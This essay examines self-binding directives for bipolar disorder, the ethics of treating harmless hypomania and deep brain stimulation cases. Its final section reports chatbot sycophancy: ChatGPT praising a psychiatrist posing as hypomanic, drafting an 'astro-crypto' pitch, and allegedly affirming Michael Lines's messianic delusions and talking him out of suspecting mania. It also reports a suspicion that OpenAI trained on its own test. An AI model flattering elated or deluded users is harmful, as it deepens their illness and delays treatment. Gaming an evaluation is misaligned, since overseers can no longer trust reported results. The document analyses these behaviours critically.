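A self-binding directive moves the consent from after the treatment to before it, so the doctor no longer has to guess whether Ruth will thank him. Another name for it is a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for such directives. It has done so since 2008, with new rules from January 2020. For van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, researchers interviewed seven Dutch patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. In outline, the process runs as follows:

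1. *Writing it.* While she is well, the patient writes the directive with her psychiatrist. Relatives can help, and so can a peer expert, someone with experience of mental illness who works for the service. She describes the signs that should set it off and the treatment she wants.
2. *Checking it.* A clinician assesses whether she has the capacity to make the directive, and a medical director may review it.
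3. *Noticing the trigger.* In one Dutch directive, the triggers are manic symptoms or the patient reducing or stopping her medication. Either should lead to immediate admission and a drug that she has named.
4. *Getting authorization.* A court must approve the compulsory care. The directive allows this before the patient has become as great a danger as Dutch law would otherwise require.
5. *Going over it afterwards.* The patient and her clinicians discuss what happened and update the document. One patient said that each episode had taught her which drugs to ask for.

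The difficulty is deciding when Ruth can revoke her directive. If she could cancel it whenever she liked, it would not bind her in June, but if she never could, she would be stuck with an opinion she might really have abandoned. The natural rule is that she can revoke it only while she has capacity, but she may still have capacity in the first days of a high, when early treatment would do the most good.

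Gergel and colleagues explain that this difficulty has held directives back more than any other. Some theorists would enforce a directive whether or not the patient has capacity. Others would rely on the level of risk, her long-term values or a sliding scale of capacity. The first approach would allow doctors to follow Ruth's March opinion over her objections in June even if she were fully competent, which needs a much stronger defense than overruling her when she can't weigh the decision.

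Dutch experience suggests that delay is a more common problem than haste. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues that everyone, including the court, had agreed a patient needed immediate treatment, yet the authorization did not come within the expected three days. In another case, the ward learned only after a week that a patient's directive asked for immediate medication. Some episodes go from mild to dangerous faster than any court could act. The researchers favor a procedure in which a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. Few Dutch patients have made directives, partly because many professionals know little about them.

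### What patients think of binding themselves

Gergel and colleagues analyzed a 2017 online survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it. (Van Melle and colleagues give 69% for the same survey, but 719 of 932 is 77%.) Gergel's team then analyzed the reasons that 565 respondents gave.

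| View of self-binding | People who gave reasons | Said illness distorts their thinking | Said their thinking when ill is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 463 | 89% | 2% |
| Undecided | 37 | 22% | 14% |
| Against | 65 | 12% | 40% |

Most supporters said mainly that they could not decide properly when ill and that the opinions they held when well were the ones to follow, rather than arguing from danger. Supporters were also more likely than opponents to have been detained in hospital (about 36% compared with 25%). One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain her if necessary, wrote that "it gives back the power to me".

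The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want this option, but the 77% probably overstates how many. Only about 6% of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers, and 87% of those who gave reasons were white British. The question also said that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea, and asked whether an advance plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it. It did not mention force, and someone could say yes because her plan *refuses* a drug. Several supporters were also thinking of depression that had made them want to die, so their answers do not show that they wanted protection from a good mood.

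One opponent did enjoy being manic, felt happy and productive in that state, and did far more damage when severely depressed. The respondent expected a psychiatrist drafting a directive to press for treatment of the manias too, and did not expect to win the argument. If a patient signed under that pressure, the directive would record the doctor's wishes.

### Objections, and what England is trying

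Relatives could apply the same pressure. One respondent who rejected directives described a controlling family. Others pointed out that people change their minds and forget to update the paperwork. A regular review and an expiry date would prevent much of the problem of outdated directives, but wouldn't help someone who changes her mind a week after signing.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further in its objection and wants to abolish both capacity assessment and involuntary treatment, although it also supports the right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that some patients plan ahead by asking for involuntary treatment. An absolute ban would therefore override those patients' considered wishes. This reply does not address the objection of the opponent in the survey who wrote that "even when I'm mad, I'm still a human" with a right to make bad decisions.

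The Dutch interviewees did not raise such fundamental objections, but van Melle and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the objections therefore do not apply in practice. All seven patients already had a directive, and the professionals had worked with them, so the people most likely to object were not interviewed. The interviews still cast doubt on an assumption that most of the UK respondents seemed to make, that the move from healthy to distorted thinking is clear. A Dutch patient whose directive allowed "a bit of excitement" found it hard to say when excitement became hypomania. Both could be right, since a severe episode is easy to recognize afterwards but hard to recognize in its first week.

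England is moving toward a weaker kind of document, which records a patient's preferences but is not designed to bind her against a later refusal. The Mental Health Act 2025 provides for services to offer patients an advance choice document, a written statement of their wishes about treatment, made while they have capacity. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a South London trust introduced these documents ahead of the Act, with senior professionals from outside the patient's team to help write and review them. That independence could help a patient who fears pressure from her psychiatrist.

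Advance documents in general seem to reduce compulsion. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which they cut involuntary admissions by 25% and 23%. Fewer involuntary admissions may be the wrong measure of success for a self-binding directive, because early detention may be what the patient asked for.

Doctors in Switzerland must follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. But Ruth's current wishes in June are the ones she wanted her psychiatrist to ignore.

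### A man who chose to be manic

People usually use self-binding to commit themselves to treatment for a high. In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) report the case of a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who, while calm, chose the high instead. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain to relieve his symptoms with an electric current. The stimulation let him move reasonably well, but it also made him manic. He became chaotic and grandiose, ran up serious debts and lost the ability to make decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that let him move without making him manic.

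He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors judged him competent while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose the psychiatric ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

The case report does not record that he wanted the euphoria. He presumably wanted to move and accepted the mania so that he could. But he knew what the mania had done to him, and he chose it while calm. If a calm decision has authority because the person can weigh the consequences, it has that authority whether she accepts a high or gives one up. A psychiatrist who honors Ruth's directive only when she uses it to request treatment is relying on his own opinion of mania.

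This choice was easier to respect than a similar one would be for most people with bipolar disorder. His alternative was being bedridden, which is much worse than a tremor from lithium. On a ward, he could do less damage to his finances and his family. His doctors could also turn the current down and ask him again, whereas doctors can't briefly return a bipolar patient to her ordinary mood to check whether she still agrees.

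That same control created a problem, because by setting the device, the doctors decided which state of mind the patient would be in when answering their question. Leentjens and colleagues point out that the accepted views of competence did not account for a treatment that could do this. In a later article about brain stimulation, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that a changed personality is not bad in itself, since divorce and bereavement change people too. They think the change should be judged by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. For Ruth that only restates the conflict, because she finds a high liberating in June and disruptive in September.

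A calm person could also use a directive to preserve a mild high. The survey respondent who enjoyed mania might ask for prompt treatment of every depression but no treatment of an elevated mood unless, say, two nights pass without sleep or a partner reports spending above a set amount. Such a directive would be closer to the original story than most Ulysses contracts are, because Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could safely hear the song. This would be reasonable for someone with bipolar II whose hypomanias have never become manias. In someone with bipolar I, mild highs often become manias, and the partner's report could easily come too late.

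## If hypomania were stable and safe, would there be any reason to prevent it?

When a patient asks her doctors to leave a mild high untreated, the risk lies mainly in what the high may lead to. Suppose it led to nothing bad. Nora, an invented patient, is hypomanic for two weeks every spring and every autumn. She never becomes depressed, so weighing her good weeks against her bad ones already favors leaving her untreated. In thirty years, none of her episodes has grown into mania. She later stands by every decision she makes while hypomanic. Her husband and children have no complaints and even look forward to the episodes.

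Nora still meets the manual's criteria for hypomania. She sleeps four hours and feels rested, talks more than usual and gets far more done, and everyone who knows her notices the change. She could hardly also have inflated self-esteem, because someone who overrates herself will eventually misjudge something. But she has no diagnosis, because she is neither distressed nor impaired. Anyone who still wants to prevent her hypomania has to object to the state itself.

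### Highs without lows

The clinical psychologist David Ho may be close to a real Nora. According to BPS Research Digest's *Psychologist who experiences mania without depression says "madness" can be enriching* (2016), he published a study of himself that describes 17 periods of mania or elevated mood between 1997 and 2015, with no depression. Each lasted between a week and two months. He felt confident, generous and mystically calm, and his goal is now "to lead a dignified normal life enriched by madness". He also had insomnia, great mental fatigue, some confusion and some anguish, and once broke down in tears while lecturing. He has learned to tell when an episode is coming and to take precautions in public.

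Ho says that he avoided delusions of grandeur, but he also says that he could suddenly play weiqi (Go) like an advanced player and that he healed a badly injured knee by directing the energy in his body. People who knew about the injury could confirm that the knee got better, but not why. BPS Research Digest notes that no outside expert has corroborated his account. His account is good evidence of how the episodes felt to him and how much he values them, but much weaker evidence of his judgment at the time or of what his friends and family went through.

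Lindsey, a ski coach interviewed for Scientific American's *Mania May Be a Mental Illness in Its Own Right*, has not been depressed in the 18 years since her first mania and calls herself the happiest person she knows. She has also been hospitalized five times and jailed more than once. During one episode she buried her belongings near a railroad track, abandoned the car and hopped a freight train. Later she wandered into a fenced-off electrical area to pick daisies and insisted that a police officer arrest her. She stayed euphoric even when a guard pepper-sprayed her. She now takes an antipsychotic, which she compares to "a dose of sadness, hunger, fatigue and pain". Her mania hasn't made her miserable, either during episodes or afterward, but it could easily have killed her, and she says she feels selfish because of how it affects her family.

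Psychiatrists call this pattern unipolar mania. *Prevalence of unipolar mania in bipolar I disorder* (Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 studies and estimated that 21% of people with bipolar I have had mania but no depression, or 15% counting only the better studies. The share tends to shrink the longer researchers follow patients. *Prevalence and characteristics of unipolar mania in a low-income country setting*, a study from rural Ethiopia, found the pattern in 100 of 240 people, but followed them for only two and a half years on average. Scientific American describes an American study of 229 bipolar patients, 27 of whom had no history of depression at the start. Over a follow-up of up to 20 years, 20 of those 27, or about three-quarters, became depressed.

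If depression were simply an aftereffect of mania, as Koukopoulos and Ghaemi argue, it is still hard to see how the seven could have had repeated manias for decades and never become depressed.

Mania without depression is still not safe, though. *Characterizing the clinical profile of mania without major depressive episodes* (Bartoli, Nasti and colleagues, 2023) compared people with unipolar mania, who had manias but no depressions, to people who had both. The unipolar group had a quarter of the odds of a past suicide attempt and about a third of the odds of an anxiety disorder, but twice the odds of psychosis. They had also been in hospital more often, although the evidence for this is weaker.

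All this research is about mania. Someone who has harmless hypomanias and no depressions has no reason to see a psychiatrist, so if there are many people like Nora, researchers have mostly missed them.

### Highs that don't end

If Nora felt this way all year, she would no longer be hypomanic, because the manual requires a change from the person's usual self. Her friends would say she had a sunny, tireless personality. Psychiatrists call this a hyperthymic temperament. Barkhatova, Churkina and Sorokin (2024), in *Typology of hyperthymic personalities with affective phases*, require at least four traits from a list that includes being eloquent, funny, self-confident, optimistic, energetic and always busy with plans. Such people rarely ask for help, and clinicians tend to regard the temperament as part of their character, so there are few figures on how common it is.

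The limited research looks mildly favorable. *The association between affective temperaments and depressive symptoms* (2023) found that Polish medical students with more hyperthymic traits had slightly fewer depressive symptoms. In *Trait-Related Impulsivity, Affective Temperaments and Mood Disorders* (2022), a study of patients with mood disorders, hyperthymia was the only temperament not linked to impulsivity, which causes much of the harm in mania. But people describe their own temperament on a questionnaire, and someone who ticks "cheerful" on one form will probably not tick "gloomy" on the next, so a weak correlation between the two forms is poor evidence that the temperament protects anyone.

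*Combining predominant polarity and affective spectrum concepts in bipolar disorder* (2024) also suggests that hyperthymic people may be more prone to mania. All 50 people Barkhatova and colleagues studied were patients with mood episodes. And a hyperthymic person's usual mood may be much milder than Nora's was in April.

Still, it is odd to call a woman lucky if she has been in high spirits for forty years but ill if it has been two weeks. A sudden rise in mood can be a warning sign of mania, while a constant high mood is a much weaker one. That is a good reason to treat the two women differently in practice, but it does not apply to Nora, whose rises in mood have never led to anything worse.

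### The man who wanted to be a little happier

Ho, Lindsey and people with a hyperthymic temperament did not choose their moods. A 33-year-old German man asked a doctor for his. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the battery needed changing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives the results:

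| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which he felt roughly normal. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to vary so that good events can feel good. The man gave in and went home. Eventually he stopped coming to his checkups, and his doctors lost track of him.

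Synofzik discussed the case with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012). They argued that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic settings just because a patient wants them to, as patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker either. They did not think raising someone's happiness with electricity was wrong in itself, but they objected that nobody had shown it would do a person good and that it was expensive, at $20,000 for the device and at least $50,000 for the operation.

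The cost is a good argument against operating on healthy people, but this man already had the electrodes. Anna Pacholczyk had made that point a year earlier in *DBS makes you feel good!*, where she imagines a patient called Philip whose stimulator has five settings. At the first he is just short of depressed, at the second he feels average, and at the third he is very cheerful and energetic. At the fourth he is often ecstatic and misjudges some situations, and at the fifth he is manic and can't legally make his own treatment decisions. If the third setting would give Philip the life he wants, she argues, the doctor has to explain why he can't have it, especially since he has already been through the risks of surgery and can't easily go to another specialist.

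Others think that happiness is not a doctor's business. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She also warned that stimulating people's reward system will lead them to demand more and more current. But doctors also prescribe contraception and vaccinate healthy people, as Pacholczyk points out, so medicine can't be only for bringing sick people back to zero.

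The pacemaker comparison is weak as well. A patient can't feel which heart rate is best for him, but nobody knows better than he does how a mood feels. What this man did not know was how he would be after six months at 4 volts, since he had tried it only briefly. Synofzik did not know either. One more volt had brought an ecstasy almost out of control, and a different patient shows how narrow the margin can be. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a man whose hypomania grew worse at 3 volts or more and subsided at 1 volt. (The electrodes were in another part of the brain, so the voltages aren't comparable.)

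Synofzik could perhaps have offered the man a week's trial at a higher setting, with a relative watching him, and then returned him to 3 volts for the decision. Meier and D'Sa (2025) argue in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that doctors should use the reversibility of stimulation to find out what a patient authentically prefers. A trial would have been riskier if the man had held the controls. Nautilus describes a case from 1986 in which a woman with an electrode for chronic pain discovered that high settings felt erotic. She spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used.

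### Raising everyone's mood

David Pearce, who thinks that today's normal mood is too low, has a proposal that would avoid one of Synofzik's worries. In his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes using biotechnology to raise the whole range of human feeling, so that moods still rise and fall with events but even the worst of them is pleasant. Suppose that people's moods now run from −10 to +10, and that their descendants' run from +20 to +40. A descendant who loses her job drops from +35 to +22. She can tell from the drop that something has gone wrong and has a reason to fix it, although she never suffers.

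A drop in mood from very good to good might not move anyone to act. People with a hyperthymic temperament are modest evidence for Pearce's view, since they seem to get plenty done without much misery to drive them. But they have bad days, so they can't show what people who never had one would be like.

In the IEET article, Gareth John, who has bipolar disorder, considers Pearce's hopes in light of his own life. He would give up his depressions without hesitation but is less sure about his hypomanias, which bring him creativity and euphoria. He would like to control how long and how intense they are. He also says the illness has been extremely destructive, citing three past marriages, lost jobs and ten suicide attempts. He agrees with Pearce that researchers should study what is good about elevated states, but he found nothing on mania as a positive condition in the research collected on Pearce's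 websites.

A contributor to an online forum more modestly proposed finding a way to induce controlled, stable hypomania in volunteers. The writer had once been hypomanic for a few months and had never been so productive or enthusiastic, but severe psychosis and then a long depression followed. The writer had found that a newer antipsychotic could stop a hypomania from starting, and suggested that drugs might hold a person's mood at the pleasant level and keep it from rising further or falling.

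One person replied that hypomania tends to be unstable because confidence breeds more confidence, much as in Mansell's model, until the mood escalates or reality brings it down. If so, the overconfidence that makes hypomania unstable is also part of what makes it enjoyable. Another person doubted that there was a clear target, since one person's hypomania might be another's normal, and recommended sleep and exercise. A third thought that mania did permanent damage but that anything between normal and slightly manic might be desirable.

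The proposal also needs two drugs, one to raise mood and one to cap it, and an antipsychotic that prevents hypomania could at best serve as the second. The first reply is convincing about what is possible today, but it doesn't show that a stable hypomania would be bad if someone could produce it.

### Is something wrong with the feeling itself?

Suppose Nora's sister dies and Nora goes on feeling marvelous. She has harmed nobody, but most people would think something was wrong. The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that people have reasons to feel some things and not others, much as they have reasons for what they believe. On this view, Nora has a reason to grieve, and a mood that stops her from grieving, however pleasant, makes her miss something.

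This is an objection to a mood that doesn't respond to events. If Nora's hypomania lifts her spirits in an ordinary April but she can still weep for her sister, most of the objection no longer applies. Pearce's descendants are a harder case because their moods respond to a death only by becoming less blissful, and someone could reasonably doubt that a mood of +22 can be grief.

The demand that feelings fit a person's circumstances can also favor a mood-raising drug. A healthy man with good friends and work he likes may wake up flat every morning, less glad than he has reason to be. Besides, moods are often not about anything in particular. If Nora is delighted with a mediocre poem she has written, her delight doesn't fit the poem, but it is less clear what her general cheerfulness would have to fit.

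A different worry is that good feelings may not be all that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

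Unlike someone in the machine's tank, Nora really does paint the house and call her old friends, probably more in April than in February. The machine is a better comparison for a patient of the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, who described her case to a Dutch newspaper. Her stimulator suddenly made her very happy without reducing her compulsions, and she asked Denys to leave it as it was. He switched it off, saying that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. The current had caused her happiness, but nothing in her life had improved to give her a reason for it.

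Even so, Denys's patient was not deceived, because she knew about the electrodes and the compulsions. She might sensibly have preferred being happy with compulsions to being miserable with them. Nozick's example gives people a reason not to give up a real life for a pleasant illusion, but as far as Denys's account shows, she was not giving up anything real.

### The case for calling happiness a disorder

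A 1992 satire by the British psychologist Richard Bentall makes it difficult for a doctor to defend preventing Nora's hypomania just because it is a disorder, without finding anything wrong with her feelings. Bentall proposed adding happiness to the diagnostic manuals as "major affective disorder, pleasant type". In *Is happiness a psychiatric disorder?*, Cook summarizes his argument that happiness is statistically abnormal, accompanies risky conditions such as obesity and alcoholism, and probably involves a disturbance of the central nervous system, since stimulating the brain can produce it. Happy people also have trouble recalling unpleasant events. Bentall considered the objection that people don't regard happiness as bad, and dismissed it as scientifically irrelevant.

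The joke depends on that last step. Hypomania passes the other tests about as well as happiness does, since it is unusual, has recognizable symptoms, involves the brain and changes how people think. If those tests are enough to make hypomania a disorder, they make happiness one too. Classifying only hypomania as a disorder requires some other difference between them, and the obvious candidate is harm, which Nora's hypomania doesn't cause.

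A defender of the diagnosis could instead argue that the mechanism controlling Nora's mood is faulty. The American scholar Jerome Wakefield holds that a disorder is a harmful failure of some mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Perhaps mood is supposed to rise when things go well, and Nora's rises because it is April. That would distinguish her from someone who is happy about a new grandchild. But Wakefield requires harm as well as failure, so on his account Nora has no disorder. Someone could drop the harm requirement and say that she has a harmless disorder, but as Nordenfelt points out, an illness is not in itself a reason for treatment.

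### Refusing to create a high and insisting on ending one

Nora could have good reasons to give up her hypomanias. She might want to feel her sister's death fully, or distrust a joy that depends on the date. Those would be reasons for her to ask for a drug, but they don't entitle a doctor to press one on her, just as a doctor may not medicate a man for being cheerful at a funeral. Removing a high against someone's wishes would require grounds that Nora's case leaves out, such as serious danger to other people, or danger to a patient who can no longer weigh it. Even when there is good reason to predict depression, a capable patient should normally weigh that risk for herself.

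A doctor needs much less justification to refuse to create a high than to treat one against the patient's wishes. Patients' right to refuse treatment is stronger than any right to demand it, and a doctor who produces a state is partly responsible for its effects. Synofzik could reasonably refuse because nobody knew what months at 4 volts would do, though that reason would weaken if a careful trial went well. Concern that the patient's feelings would not fit their circumstances, or would weaken their contact with reality, could also justify a refusal, particularly if the patient wanted a mood that no event could lower. Calling the high a "disorder" would not strengthen any of these reasons.

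Lowering the voltage by the same amount can either refuse a patient something new or take away something he already has. Suppose that Synofzik's patient had gone home at 4 volts by mistake and come back a year later with a job, new friends and no sign of hypomania. Lowering the voltage to 3 would then take away part of a life he had built, and Synofzik would need a much better reason than he had on the day after the battery change. Denys's patient had not had time to build anything, but she already had a feeling she valued, so Denys also owed her more than saying that happiness was not his job.

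A year at 4 volts would also have supplied the missing evidence. Nora's thirty harmless years are evidence of the same kind, and they are a better guide to her case than any clinic average. It is harder to say how long a record has to be, because 20 of the 27 American patients with no history of depression later developed it. A 22-year-old who has had three harmless hypomanias has very little evidence that future ones will be harmless, and her doctor should tell her so.

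## How do today's chatbots respond to a user whose mood is rising?

A person whose mood is rising may not see a doctor for weeks, but she can talk to a chatbot at three in the morning. It answers at once and will discuss one idea after another for as long as she likes. Whether it encourages her depends partly on what its developers rewarded in training.

### Why agreement does well in training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it toward answers that people like. To do this, they have people compare or rate answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted ratings. Some developers also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during ordinary chats.

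Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has slept three hours, feels superb and will resign tomorrow to start a company. The chatbot could congratulate him on his courage or ask how long his savings would last. He would probably rate the congratulations higher. If he comes to regret resigning six weeks later, nobody changes that rating, so the chatbot's training reflects his initial pleasure but not the harm that followed. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy".

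Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants trusted sycophantic answers more and were more likely to want to use the same chatbot again. A company that judged its chatbot by trust or repeat visits would therefore count flattery as a success. The study was not about mania, but an elated person probably likes agreement at least as much as anyone else. In Mansell's loop, interpreting a good mood as a sign of something wonderful pushes the mood higher, and a chatbot can supply that interpretation whenever the user asks.

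In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the answers had become too flattering. According to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, the company had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, and it called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The BBC reported at the time that ChatGPT had praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

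Reports of delusions linked to ChatGPT rose sharply after the update, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, though some of the rise may reflect publicity. OpenAI has since had 170 clinicians write responses for users who show signs of a mental health emergency, according to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*. In February 2026 it also retired GPT-4o, the model that much of the evidence about chatbots and mania comes from.

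### A psychiatrist pretends to be hypomanic

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. In *Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial, he suggests chatbots might also intensify mania more directly. They could reinforce an elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage sexual adventures and lead people to sleep less.

To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. By its third reply, ChatGPT was telling him he had earned his thrill. It drafted a suggestive message to a waitress he claimed to be flirting with during a family dinner. It also named his "astro-crypto" company and wrote a pitch for it, in which the currency's value would change with the positions of the planets.

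Østergaard then stopped pretending, explained that he had been testing whether chatbots were risky for people prone to mental disorder, and asked if ChatGPT could see the problem. The reply clearly listed the risks, including the reinforcement of manic thinking. Østergaard wonders whether a chatbot could run a check like this throughout a conversation, without being asked. It might be able to, but his exchange is weak evidence for that, because he had just told ChatGPT what the problem was and a sycophantic chatbot would also have agreed. A better test would give a model conversations with hypomanic people and with people who are simply happy, offer no hints, and count how often it missed hypomania and how often it mistook happiness for hypomania.

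Østergaard admits that this was a single conversation and that his prompts may have steered the chatbot's replies. The conversation shows that ChatGPT could behave this way in 2025, but not how often it did.

### A first mania during eight weeks of ChatGPT

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, August 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for personal matters, starting with advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. According to the report, ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to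 several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff later sedated him against his will. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but the support is weak. Bipolar disorder often begins at this man's age, and people can lose a lot of sleep finishing a thesis. His heavy use of ChatGPT could itself have been an early symptom, since people in a rising mood talk more and throw themselves into projects. His recovery doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the episode, because manias end for many reasons.

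Coincidence could easily produce such a case, as a rough calculation shows. About 2.4% of people have bipolar disorder at some point. If they all first became ill in early adulthood, spread evenly over 25 years, about one person in a thousand in that age group would become ill each year. Among 100 million chatbot users of that age, there would be nearly 100,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those people would have been chatting intensely beforehand. To find out whether chatbots add to the number, researchers would need to compare heavy and light users over time and check whether the chatting or the loss of sleep came first.

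*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the sleep loss did come first, in a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic or manic. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. The drugs alone could explain the episode, but ChatGPT reportedly affirmed his "spiritual awakening", played down the possibility of mania and contradicted medical advice. A chatbot that does this can cause harm even if it had no part in starting the mania, because it may delay treatment.

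Østergaard's team has also searched the records of thousands of psychiatric patients. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the team found cases of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs or encouraging self-harm, and Fortune (2026) reports that some cases involved mania. The records can't give a reliable rate, because they include chats only if a doctor knew about them and thought them worth writing down.

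### The lawsuit over Michael Lines

On July 1, 2026, Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following account is his lawyers' allegation, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

Lines was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024, and that autumn he told GPT-4o about the diagnosis and his medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which had to divert to Denver. On March 1 he wrote to GPT-4o that he believed he was the "son of man", a title of Jesus, but couldn't really believe it and felt lost and alone. He said he was worried about being "in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o answered that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was part of "confirming what is real". Later that month it called the episode on the plane "a sign, a summons" and wrote to him as Jesus. When he talked of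 leaving, it encouraged him, and at the end of March he took an overdose. He survived and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing. A spokesperson said the company trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward real-world support, according to *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*, a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

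The chatbot may well not have started this mania. Lines already had the diagnosis, and the episode on the plane came before the worst of the alleged chats. His questions had turned religious before the flight, but that could have been an early sign of the illness. The more damaging allegation is that he suspected he was manic and GPT-4o talked him out of the idea. The manic patients whom Martin and colleagues interviewed all denied being manic, whereas Lines, at least on March 1, could still consider that he might be. A friend could have used that doubt to suggest calling his doctor.

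By late March he had also written that he was no longer having fun and was only suffering. If the allegations are true, the chatbot was reinforcing a grandiose belief in someone who was miserable, so a safeguard that detected only high spirits would have missed him.

Brinsa points out that the worst exchanges took place in March, before the April update, so the update can't have caused them and withdrawing it could not have fixed the underlying problem. Lines wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm automatically. That might have helped on the last day, but it would not have affected the conversation on March 1.

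At least one other suit explicitly concerns mania. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man with no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT's constant affirmation led to manic episodes, delusions and more than 60 days in hospital, according to Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*. In a 2026 suit, a student named DeCruise alleges that ChatGPT compared him to Jesus and told him he had awakened it. The news report *Lawsuit* states that he then spent a week in hospital and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, but the diagnosis alone does not establish that he was manic during the chats.

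### How often it happens, and whether newer models do better

In its October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 560,000 people.

This large number doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. If 1% of users had bipolar I and were fully manic as often as Judd's patients, in 2.3% of weeks, then 0.023% of users would be manic in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect. People with schizophrenia and other psychotic illnesses would add to that. The estimate also depends on what OpenAI's software can detect, and the software presumably misses most hypomania, which can look like ordinary enthusiasm.

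The same post reported that an updated version of GPT-5 handled difficult mental health conversations better. OpenAI measured this in three ways.

| Method | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | The earlier GPT-5 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 answers | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | The earlier GPT-5 | 89% |

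The last figure comes from a rise in satisfactory answers from 27% to 92%. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a critical commentary on the post, raises the suspicion that OpenAI had in effect trained the model on the test, because the other results were much weaker. The suspicion is reasonable, although the methods used different conversations and comparisons. The clinicians' ratings are probably the best guide, and they suggest a real but moderate improvement. The commentary also includes the objections that the new behavior probably often begins after some damage is done, and that a high score shows only that the model does what OpenAI wants, which may not help the user.

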